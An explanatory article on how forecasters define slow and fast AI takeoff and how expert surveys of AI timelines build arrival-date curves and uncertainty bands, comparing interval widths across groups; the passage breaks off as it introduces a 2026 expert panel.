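# Slow and fast takeoff in AI forecasts, and how wide their uncertainty intervals are

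## What do "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" mean in a forecast?

A *timeline* is a forecast of the date at which artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated milestone, such as the ability to do every job that people now do. *Takeoff* is the transition from a lower stated level of capability to a much higher one, and takeoff speed is how long that transition takes. Forecasters often draw both as curves, and readers easily confuse them because discussions of both use words such as "fast", "slow" and "steep".

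### Timeline and takeoff

AI might reach human level early or late, and in either case it might then pass through takeoff within months or improve slowly for decades. The phrase "slow takeoff" on its own therefore doesn't indicate the decade in which takeoff starts.

Early arrival followed by slow takeoff is a common forecast. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster writing on Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) within a few years, but expect it to change the physical world only very slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, allows for this position by separating three stages: a capability exists somewhere, organisations put it to use, and society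 measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

Forecasters disagree about whether early AGI makes a fast takeoff more or less likely. Tom Davidson, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, ties early arrival to fast takeoff. He reasons that if AGI is easy to build, it must need only a little more computing power than weaker but useful AI, so developers will cross that gap quickly. Cotra also expects slower takeoff to go with later dates. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite, that a slow and continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Until this dispute is settled, a forecaster's date for AGI is poor evidence of their view of takeoff speed.

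### Three definitions of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked how long it will take to get from a machine of general human-level intelligence to one that is radically superintelligent. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Behind these categories stands a simple equation:

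rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely because he expected optimization power to grow sharply after a "crossover" point, when the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself. The guide's author doubts this argument and considers its most controversial step to be the claim that rapid progress before crossover will either become explosive on its own or bring crossover close.

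In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth rather than intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should precede a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means growth of 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. The test follows from Christiano's argument for expecting a slow takeoff, which is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and a slightly worse AGI would already transform the economy.

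Christiano's test uses output, so it can be applied to historians' estimates, and by that test a fast takeoff would be rare but would have precedents. In a note for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for periods in which gross world product doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. He found two. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the records for that period are sparse.

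Davidson measures takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them (his central estimate is about three years). He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace everyone who does those tasks. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A 5% threshold might reflect a single success such as automated driving, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. He values the 20% level at roughly $10 trillion a year, because about half of the world's $100 trillion output goes to human labour.

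Bostrom's takeoff therefore begins at human-level AI, about where Davidson's ends. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thinks the more important disagreement is over how long it takes to get from AI that has a huge impact but falls short of people to AI that matches them. Christiano's measure depends instead on how much businesses actually use AI. Two hypothetical futures show how much these differences matter.

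In the first scenario, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2045, but regulators and cautious firms keep it out of most workplaces, so world output grows at its usual pace. AI becomes superintelligent three days after it reaches human level, and output doubles within the following year. In the second scenario, AI goes from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 to all of them in 2032. Firms use it at once, and output doubles between 2031 and 2035. Further progress is hard, so superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2065, and output doubles in a single year only after that.

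| Definition | Stalled adoption | Rapid adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | 3 days (fast) | 33 years (slow) |
| Christiano: order of the output doublings | One-year doubling comes first (fast) | Four-year doubling comes first (slow) |
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 15 years (long) | 2 years (short) |

Those futures are extreme, but the definitions can also disagree about an ordinary one. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part grows rapidly from a tiny base, it barely affects the total until shortly before it dominates. Suppose it grows fivefold every year while the rest grows by 3%. The first year in which world output doubles will begin when the AI part is about a third the size of the rest, and output will have risen by only about half over the preceding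 four years. By Christiano's test that is a fast takeoff, even though the AI part grows at the same rate throughout.

For such reasons some forecasters distrust output as a measure of takeoff, and *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using it for dates as well as speeds. Davidson considered defining takeoff as the time it takes annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) to rise from 5% to 30%. He preferred to use the share of tasks AI can do, because bottlenecks could hold GDP back while AI capabilities grew explosively. He concedes that this share is hard to measure and that the list of tasks in an economy keeps changing. Outsiders could at least check Christiano's test, because statisticians already publish output figures.

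The everyday use of "slow" has also drifted. Cotra describes a "slow" view on which the world becomes unrecognisable within years of AI automating science, which Bostrom would have called moderate. "Slow" also doesn't mean the same as "continuous". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is still steep. Forecasts can also measure takeoff from different starting points. Cotra notes that people with the shortest timelines often have a milder kind of AGI in mind, which makes the takeoff from AGI to superintelligence longer.

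### The milestones that surveys ask about

Surveys of AI researchers are mostly about dates. The main series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, which had 2,778 respondents, and sets out the two milestones that matter most here.

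*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can outperform people at every task and also cost less. *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) exists once it is possible, for every occupation, to build machines that do the job better than people and at a lower cost. For both questions, respondents should ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and follow the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, a world with HLMI would seem to have FAOL already or be close to it.

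Both are single points in time, so a date for either is a timeline and does not specify takeoff speed. HLMI falls near the start of Bostrom's takeoff and a little after the end of Davidson's, because HLMI includes physical work and Davidson's measure covers only the cognitive part of each job.

Even specialists mix up these definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out, and in one passage they define Davidson's takeoff by Bostrom's start and end points. They also list a weaker definition of HLMI from a 2016 paper by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which requires machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. A forecast labelled "HLMI" may therefore use either definition.

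### Two kinds of curve

An *arrival-date curve* plots, for each year, the probability that AI has reached the milestone by then, so it can only rise or stay level. Statisticians call it a cumulative distribution function, and survey researchers can draw one by fitting a smooth function to a few answers from each respondent. A *capability path* plots AI's level of ability in each year, such as the share of tasks it can do.

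In an invented example, AI can do 40 of 100 listed tasks in 2026, and the milestone is 50. A gradualist expects AI to master one more task each year and is confident in that pace. She gives a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by 2035, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2037. Her probability curve for the arrival date rises steeply even though she expects capability to grow slowly.

Her colleague believes that AI will stay at 40 until somebody makes a missing discovery, and will then reach 100 within a year. He gives the discovery a 10% chance of coming by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. His arrival-date curve is nearly flat, even though capability jumps suddenly in every path he considers possible. He expects a faster takeoff than she does, but is much less sure of the date.

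A graph of average expectations can hide this. For 2050, the colleague gives even odds that AI will be able to do 40 tasks or 100, so his average is 70, and the line through his averages climbs smoothly for decades. But he expects AI to spend at most a few months near 70. Anyone who reads the line as the path he expects AI to follow will wrongly conclude that he expects a slow takeoff.

### Three kinds of range

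A *percentile* of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has that percent chance of having happened. The colleague's 10th percentile is 2030, and his 50th, the median, is 2050. A *belief interval* is the range between two percentiles, and it expresses the forecaster's own uncertainty. The colleague's belief interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile covers 60 years, and the gradualist's covers two.

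A survey of many people produces two further ranges. The *spread of opinion* is how far respondents differ from one another, for instance the range that holds the middle half of their median dates. The *confidence interval*, in the strict sense, reflects the sampling error of the survey's combined answer, which is how much that answer would vary if the survey had reached different people from the same population. Analysts often estimate it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the respondents and recalculating the result each time.

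These ranges can differ enormously within one survey. If 1,000 respondents each name a date to within a year either way, and their dates are spread evenly from 2030 to 2090, each belief interval is two years wide. The middle half of the dates runs from 2045 to 2075, a spread of 30 years. The 95% confidence interval for the median date is about four years wide. With 4,000 respondents it would shrink to about two years, while the belief intervals and the spread of dates would stay the same. If all 1,000 had instead given the colleague's curve, each belief interval would be 60 years wide and the other two ranges would be zero.

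Reports often call all three "confidence intervals", so readers can't tell from the label which one a shaded band represents. Grace and colleagues are more careful than most. Under one chart they explain that the bars, which run from 25% to 75% probability, show the participants' combined uncertainty, not estimation error. Under another they warn that the 2023 band is thinner than the 2022 one because more people answered, and that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

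## How does a survey turn answers into a curve with a band around it?

Respondents to the ESPAI give three numbers for each milestone. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's numbers, merge those curves into one and shade a band around the result. Grace and colleagues followed this procedure for the 2023 round. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) applied different versions of each step to the same answers. Some of his changes made almost no difference, but others moved the headline dates by decades.

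### Two ways of asking

The organisers split respondents at random into two groups. One group estimates how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the *fixed-probabilities* format). The other estimates how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years (the *fixed-years* format). Each person keeps the same format throughout the survey. The fixed-years FAOL question uses 50 years instead of 40 because of a mistake in an earlier round, which the organisers kept so that the rounds stayed comparable.

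Either format yields three points on a person's arrival-date curve, so the choice of format shouldn't matter, but it matters a great deal. Adamczewski gives the median answers for HLMI:

| Fixed-probabilities group | Fixed-years group |
|---|---|
| 10% chance within 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
| 50% chance within 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance within 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

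The fixed-years group puts even odds twice as far in the future as the fixed-probabilities group. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting curves, with even odds after 34 years for the first group and 17 for the second. The gap also appears in questions about single occupations. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the work of retail salespeople by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected even odds by then.

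Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally. Their headline date for HLMI is 2047, 24 years after the survey. It falls between the dates of two groups that differ, apart from chance, only in how the organisers asked the question.

The team cleaned some answers before fitting curves to them. They discarded sets of answers in which the probability fell over time, since AI can't be less likely to have reached a milestone by 2043 than by 2033. If a respondent wrote "2033" in a box meant for a number of years, the team read it as 10 years. They changed "never" to 100 million years, and they report that the exact figure made no difference to their results.

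### From three answers to one curve

Analysts need a whole curve for each person because the two groups answered about different points. One respondent may have named a year for a 90% chance, while another gave a probability for 2043, and analysts can't average those answers directly. Fixed-years answers also refer to different calendar years in each round of the survey, so comparing rounds requires estimating probabilities for years between the ones asked about.

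Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. It starts at zero on the day of the survey and has a long tail to the right. Two parameters control it: the shape *k*, which sets how lopsided the curve is, and the scale *θ*, which stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent the analysts pick the *k* and *θ* that minimise

squared error = Σ (p − F(t))²

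where p is the probability that the respondent attached to a wait of t years, F(t) is the probability on the fitted curve, and the sum runs over the three answers. With two parameters, a gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but not, in general, through three.

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. She thinks it will probably come soon but could take much longer. The gamma curve with the smallest squared error has a shape of about 4.5 and a scale of about 4.8 years. It matches her first two answers but not the third. She gave a 10% chance that HLMI would take more than 100 years, while the curve puts that chance at about one in 270,000. This happens because squared error depends only on the difference in percentage points, so a miss from 90% to nearly 100% counts no more than a miss from 50% to 60%.

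Adamczewski argues for a different penalty:

log loss = −Σ [p log F(t) + (1 − p) log(1 − F(t))]

This grows without limit as the curve approaches certainty about something the respondent doubts. He also tried "flexible" curves, which pass through all three points exactly. For the respondent above, the alternatives work out as follows:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Width from 10% to 90% |
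|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | 90 years |
| Gamma, squared error | 10% | 50% | over 99.99% | 25 years |
| Gamma, log loss | about 20% | about 37% | about 92% | about 85 years |
| Flexible curve | 10% | 50% | 90% | 90 years |

The log-loss curve restores most of her uncertainty, but it moves her even-odds date from 20 years to about 29. Only the flexible curve keeps both her uncertainty and her even-odds date.

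Adamczewski found answers like hers among real respondents. One put 90% on a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He estimates that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. When a curve missed an answer this badly for a fixed-probabilities respondent, it was always the answer for 10% or 90%. Bad fits therefore most distort the points that determine a belief interval's width. Most fits are acceptable, though. A gamma curve comes within one percentage point of 10%, 50% and 90% at the median waits of 5, 20 and 50 years.

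When Adamczewski combined all the respondents, these problems nearly vanished. Replacing squared error with log loss hardly changed the overall curve, and using flexible curves changed it only slightly more. He developed the flexible curves himself and has published the fitted results, but he keeps the full algorithm proprietary. Other standard families, such as the Weibull distribution, also made little difference. Adamczewski suggests that the many good fits outweigh the bad ones, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Another reason may be that most of the overall curve's width comes from differences between people, so errors in each person's own width matter less.

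### From many curves to one

To combine the individual curves, Grace and colleagues take the mean probability for each year:

average curve at year t = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The result mixes how unsure people are with how much they disagree. If each person's curve has a mean date and a variance, the mixture follows a simple rule:

variance of the average curve = average variance of the individual curves + variance of the individuals' mean dates

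The 1,000 respondents in the previous section each name a date to within a year either way, and their dates are spread evenly from 2030 to 2090. Their individual uncertainty contributes at most 1 squared year to the variance of the average forecast, and their disagreement contributes about 300. The average curve climbs in nearly a straight line for six decades. Its 10th percentile is 2036 and its 90th is 2084, so it looks like the forecast of one person whose 10th-to-90th percentile range spans 48 years, although no respondent's range spans more than two. A gentle slope in a survey's average curve may therefore come from respondents who are each quite confident but disagree with one another.

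Disagreement between respondents seems to account for much of the flatness of the average FAOL curve. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents' fitted curves gave for particular years. For 2080 and 2100 he found one big cluster near zero and another near 100%, and he calls opinion on the question extremely polarised. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median waits for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL were 40, 70 and 100 years. A person who gave exactly those answers would have a belief interval of 60 years, but the average curve takes nearly 800 years to rise from 20% to 80%. The comparison is rough, because the three medians needn't describe any actual person and the fixed-years group gave later forecasts. The HLMI answers were also skewed, but Adamczewski saw no such split in them.

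A minority of respondents can also keep an average curve below a given level for a very long time. If 21% of respondents gave FAOL no chance before the year 2800, the average could not exceed 79% before then, even if everyone else were certain of it. In the actual data, most respondents' curves show FAOL as nearly certain by 2500, but a sizeable group with low probabilities keeps the average far below the median.

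Taking the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year, instead of the mean, removes this effect. In the example with 1,000 respondents, the median curve stays near zero until about 2059, then rises to almost 100% within two years. It shows how confident a typical respondent is, but not that respondents disagree. Adamczewski found that, for every milestone he charted, the median curve starts below the mean curve, later rises above it, and is more concentrated overall.

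Analysts could also average the years that people gave for a particular probability, such as 50%. With these data, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, which is absurd. A single "never", entered as 100 million years, adds 250,000 years to the mean of 400 answers. The median doesn't have this problem, and it gives the same curve whether the analyst applies it to years or to probabilities.

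Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme views. The ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and lowering the 1% to 0.1% only reduces it to 5.05%. The same change reduces the geometric mean of odds from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Whether this is better depends on whether a respondent who says 0.1% has good grounds for such confidence. Adamczewski couldn't use the method directly, because a single answer of 0% or 100% forces the combined result to 0% or 100%. When he first limited all the probabilities to between 10% and 90%, the result roughly matched the ordinary mean. Using the ordinary mean on these answers is therefore much like assuming that nobody was more than 90% sure of anything, which he considers an extreme correction.

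### How much the choices matter

Adamczewski compares the earlier method with his own preferred one, which uses flexible curves, takes the median, and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight:

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by | Width from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 years |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 792 years |
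| HLMI and FAOL combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 years |

The HLMI median matches the published paper, but the FAOL median of 2110 does not. Grace and colleagues report 2116, and Adamczewski cites 2116 elsewhere in his analysis without explaining the difference. He rewrote the survey's code from scratch, which might have shifted the result slightly. He might also have made a copying error, since 2110 is the 80% date in the row above. The published figure is safer to quote, though six years hardly matter on a curve this flat.

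The figure of 2843 deserves more suspicion. It can't be checked against the paper's summary of FAOL dates, which gives only the years for 10% and 50%. More importantly, the fixed-years group answered no questions about dates after 2073, and their median probability of FAOL by that year was only 10%. Beyond 2073, their curves are extrapolated using the gamma distribution. The 2843 date shows that the average curve is still far from certainty centuries from now, but it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast that anybody made.

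The combined curve is the narrowest of the three, even though it includes the FAOL answers, which are later and more scattered than the HLMI ones. Since the type of fitted curve made so little difference, the narrowing must come mainly from taking the median, which also changes the curve's shape. The average HLMI curve takes 16 years to go from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%, while the combined curve takes 25 years and then 30. The underlying answers are the same, so the narrower curve doesn't mean the experts were more certain than Grace and colleagues reported. Adamczewski says he chose the median for mathematical convenience and has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

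He is more confident about pooling the two milestones, but only moderately. Respondents date FAOL about 70 years later than HLMI, although the two definitions are nearly the same, and writers who quote the survey usually pick the earlier date. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 results, seven reported a date for either milestone. Six gave HLMI alone and one gave both. A pooled figure makes such selection harder. But it doesn't correspond to any question the organisers asked, and its even-odds date of 2073 falls between two sets of answers that are decades apart.

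Whatever the method, he advises against quoting only the year when the chance reaches 50%. For a one-sentence summary, he would report that the experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but likely (80%) to be feasible by 2103.

### Three published bands

The main charts by Grace and colleagues show a shaded 95% confidence interval around the average curve, which Adamczewski identifies as a bootstrap interval. The band has to be thin because the samples are large and every answer lies between 0% and 100%. Even if the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI were evenly split between 0% and 100%, sampling error would make the band only about five percentage points tall. For the 774 who answered about FAOL, the maximum height is about seven points.

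Adamczewski omits that band and instead shades the middle half of the respondents' curves. In 2048, when his combined curve is at 20%, the shading runs from 1% to 60%. A quarter of the respondents gave full automation by then less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than a 60% chance. In 2103 the shading runs from 25% to 100%. He tried wider bands, but one that held 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole chart, and he found even the middle 70% too wide to be very informative.

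Grace and colleagues draw each bar from the date when the average curve reaches 25% to the date when it reaches 75%. A flatter curve gives a longer bar, whether it is flat because individuals are unsure or because they disagree with each other. For HLMI, the bar must lie somewhere between 2031 and 2110.

Adamczewski acknowledges that even the middle-half band is wide partly because answers depend heavily on the wording of the question, so its width doesn't measure disagreement alone. His combined chart pools people who answered in two formats about two milestones. Two researchers with identical views could therefore land on opposite sides of the band if one was asked to name years for HLMI and the other to give probabilities for FAOL.

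## Do slower forecasts have wider intervals?

Slower forecasts usually have wider intervals when measured in years. In surveys from 2012 to 2018, people who expected advanced AI later tended to give wider ranges of dates, and respondents gave wider ranges for distant milestones than for near ones. Much of the difference disappears when the range is measured relative to the length of the wait, and sometimes it reverses.

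*Absolute width* is the number of years between two percentiles of a forecast, usually the 10th and the 90th. *Relative width* is that number divided by the median wait, the time from the forecast to its 50% date. If one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20, her absolute width is 15 years and her relative width is 1.5. A second forecaster whose dates are four times as far off, at 20, 40 and 80 years, has an absolute width of 60 years but the same relative width.

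### Near and distant milestones

The most direct evidence comes from *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020; first version released in 2019), a survey of people attending three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. It received 164 complete responses. Two of the conferences were large general meetings, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The third, the Human-Level AI conference (HLAI), was much more specialised.

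Some of the questions were about the share of all paid human tasks that AI could automate. The median answers were 21.5% for AI that existed in 2018, 40% for 2023 and 60% for 2028. These answers record what conference-goers believed before large language models reached the public, so they aren't suitable as estimates for today. Even then, individual answers covered the entire possible range, and the team saw minimal value in them for quantitative forecasting.

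Other questions asked for dates. Three of the five milestones involved a collection of specialised systems that could together do 50%, 90% or 99% of paid human tasks. The other two involved a single, broadly capable system that could do 90% or 99% of them. The combined forecasts for the easiest and the hardest milestone, in years from the survey, were:

| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Absolute width | Relative width |
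|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems do 50% of tasks | 3.4 | 11.6 | 28.4 | 25.0 years | 2.2 |
| One system does 99% of tasks | 28.3 | 56.5 | 99.1 | 70.8 years | 1.3 |

The harder milestone has an interval nearly three times as wide in years, but its median wait is almost five times as long, so its interval is much narrower relative to that wait. The respondents as a group were 90% sure that the easiest milestone would be reached by about the end of 2046, and they gave the hardest one a 10% chance of being reached by then.

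A forecast with a short median wait can easily have a large relative width. People who disagree about how much AI can do today will also disagree about how soon it will reach 50%. A ten-year gap between them is about 86% of a median wait of 11.6 years, but only about 18% of a wait of 56.5 years.

The evidence that relative width falls is weaker than the evidence that absolute width rises. In the journal article, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that 90% of tasks could be automated within 10 years and a 50% chance within 25 years. For 99% of tasks, the figures were 15 and 50 years. The wait for a 50% chance is 2.5 times the wait for a 10% chance at the lower level of automation and 3.3 times at the higher one, so relative uncertainty on the early side of the median grows with difficulty. In the combined forecasts above, the same ratio falls from 3.4 to 2.0. Part of the discrepancy may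 come from how the team combined the answers, and part from the milestones, since the article's summary doesn't specify whether its 99% figure is for one system or many.

Part of the width of these combined forecasts comes from disagreement between forecasters, as with the ESPAI's average curves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in its panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Analysts therefore have to measure each person's interval separately to learn whether people who forecast later dates are themselves less certain.

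### Early and late forecasters

Gruetzemacher and colleagues did this with a regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once. They used two outcomes for each respondent and milestone:

log(median wait) = a + b × HLAI + other characteristics

log(90% date − 10% date) = c + d × HLAI + other characteristics

Here HLAI equals 1 for people who attended the Human-Level AI conference and 0 for everyone else. The other characteristics were occupation, region and sex. The team estimated the equations jointly because a person who gives an unusually late median is also likely to give an unusually wide interval.

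Because the outcomes are logarithms, the coefficients describe proportions. For a single system that does 99% of tasks, b was −0.774 and d was −0.758. If the team used natural logarithms, as is usual, then HLAI attendees' median waits were e^−0.774, or about 0.46, times as long as those of comparable people at the other conferences. Their intervals were e^−0.758, or about 0.47, times as wide. Both shrink to a little under half. The same calculation for all five milestones gives:

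| Milestone | Median wait multiplied by | Absolute width multiplied by | Relative width multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems, 50% of tasks | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Specialised systems, 90% of tasks | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| One system, 90% of tasks | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Specialised systems, 99% of tasks | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| One system, 99% of tasks | 0.46 | 0.47 | 1.02 |

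HLAI attendees gave earlier dates and narrower intervals for every milestone. Nine of the ten coefficients are significant at the 5% level, and the exception is the median for 50% of tasks (p = 0.061). Relative width hardly changes for the three most demanding milestones. For the other two it falls by about 15%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the coefficients. The exact multipliers depend on the base of the logarithm, but when b and d are equal, the wait and the interval shrink by the same proportion in any base.

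The two groups' forecasts therefore have nearly the same shape but different timescales. If an ICML attendee gave the combined dates for the hardest milestone (28.3, 56.5 and 99.1 years), multiplying each by 0.46 would produce a typical HLAI forecast of about 13, 26 and 46 years. The interval shrinks from 71 years to 33, but it is still about 1.25 times the median wait. Three dates don't determine a whole curve, so the groups could differ in their extremes, such as the chance they give to AI never reaching the milestone.

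This weakens a claim that Gruetzemacher and colleagues list among the article's highlights, that human-level AI practitioners make "shorter and more precise" forecasts. The practitioners' intervals do cover fewer years, which matters to somebody planning a pension scheme or a training programme. But "more precise" also suggests that the group can predict when AI will arrive better than others can, and the intervals are little evidence of that. Most of the extra precision follows from expecting a shorter wait. Similarly, a driver who expects to arrive in two hours, give or take thirty minutes, isn't a better judge of traffic than one who expects to arrive in four hours, give or take an hour.

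Width may not always follow the median. For the two 90% milestones, respondents from Asia gave intervals about two and a half times as wide as those from respondents outside Asia, Europe and North America. Their medians were also later, but not significantly so. The difference in width may be a fluke, because the regression has 100 coefficients, for ten characteristics and ten outcomes, and about five would pass the 5% test by chance alone. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the HLAI results, which all point in the same direction.

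The team also compared respondents who had claimed complete certainty with those who had not. Of 157 respondents (slightly fewer than the 164 complete responses), 41 had answered 0% or 100% to at least one of a separate set of short-term questions. The team considered such answers fundamentally flawed unless the person had inside information. In forecasts for a single system that does 99% of tasks, one group's intervals (presumably those of the people who hadn't claimed certainty) were about 1.8 times as wide as the other's, but the groups' medians didn't differ significantly. How readily people claim certainty may therefore affect interval width separately from how soon they expect AI, although the team called this part of the analysis inconclusive.

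With that distinction included in the regression, HLAI attendees gave earlier and narrower forecasts than everyone else. For the hardest milestone, their median wait was 0.48 times as long and their interval 0.51 times as wide, so their interval was slightly wider relative to their median wait.

The regression also predicts individual answers poorly. *R*², the share of the variation in answers that the model accounts for, ranges from about 6% to 16% across the milestones. For the hardest milestone, it is 7.5% for medians and 5.6% for widths. The average difference between the groups is large, but many HLAI attendees must still have given later dates than many people at the other conferences, so knowing which conference someone attended only slightly improves a guess about their forecast.

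### Who attends, and who answers

HLAI attendees might have given earlier dates because they understood the subject better, or because people who already expect human-level AI soon have more reason to attend a conference about it. The regression adjusts for occupation, region and sex, but it can't adjust for what people believed before they registered, so the survey can't distinguish these explanations. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, attendees of the different conferences gave similar forecasts for automation over the following decade and diverged only on the more extreme milestones, where they had less evidence from recent progress.

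An older survey shows a similar contrast. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about their weaker version of HLMI, which only has to match a typical person in most professions. One group had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford. Müller and Bostrom say such attendees are committed to the view that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. The other groups were attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field.

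Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that the Oxford group had made the survey's forecasts earlier. The group made up 72 of the 170 respondents, and 65% of its invited members replied, compared with 31% of everyone invited. For his own survey in early 2017, Walsh used the same definition of the milestone and recruited authors from two general AI conferences, robotics experts, and readers of an article on the news site The Conversation about a computer that had beaten leading poker players. The table gives the median answers in both surveys, counting waits from 2013 for Müller and Bostrom and from 2017 for Walsh.

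| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Absolute width | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 43 years | 1.6 |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 57 years | 1.6 |
| Müller and Bostrom: most cited authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 46 years | 1.2 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 73 years | 2.0 |
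| Walsh: non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 34 years | 1.5 |
| Walsh: AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 74 years | 1.7 |
| Walsh: robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 85 years | 1.8 |

Within each survey, the group with the earliest median also has the narrowest interval in years. Walsh's three groups fit this pattern closely. The median wait and the interval's width in years both more than double from the non-experts to the robotics experts, while the relative width rises only from 1.5 to 1.8.

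Müller and Bostrom's groups show a less consistent pattern. The most cited authors gave a median date ten years later than the AGI group's, but their interval was only three years wider. The Greek researchers gave the same median as the most cited authors, with an interval 27 years wider. The samples were small, with 29 highly cited authors and 26 Greek researchers, and only about a tenth of the Greek association's members replied. Still, the comparison shows that two groups can agree on a median date and give intervals of very different widths.

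The late ends of these intervals are also the least reliable. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 people said that there would never be a 90% chance of such machines, and the published averages leave them out. Counting "never" as later than every named year would have moved the overall 90% date beyond 2075. Walsh's respondents chose from a list of dates that ended with 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". He estimated medians by interpolating between the nearest dates, but the list had no date after 2100, so 2109 and 2118 must depend on an assumption about what "after 2100" means. The exact widths of the experts' intervals are therefore unreliable, though the intervals certainly extend past 2100.

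Walsh's non-experts are the strongest evidence against treating a narrow interval as a sign of knowledge. They were readers of a news article about poker, and their interval is less than half as wide as those of the AI and robotics experts. By the standard that made HLAI attendees "more precise", they were more precise than people who publish on AI. Their interval is more likely narrow because they gave earlier dates.

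### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates from much more recent forecasts, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute runs the panel that Murphy and colleagues described, which includes both AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields.

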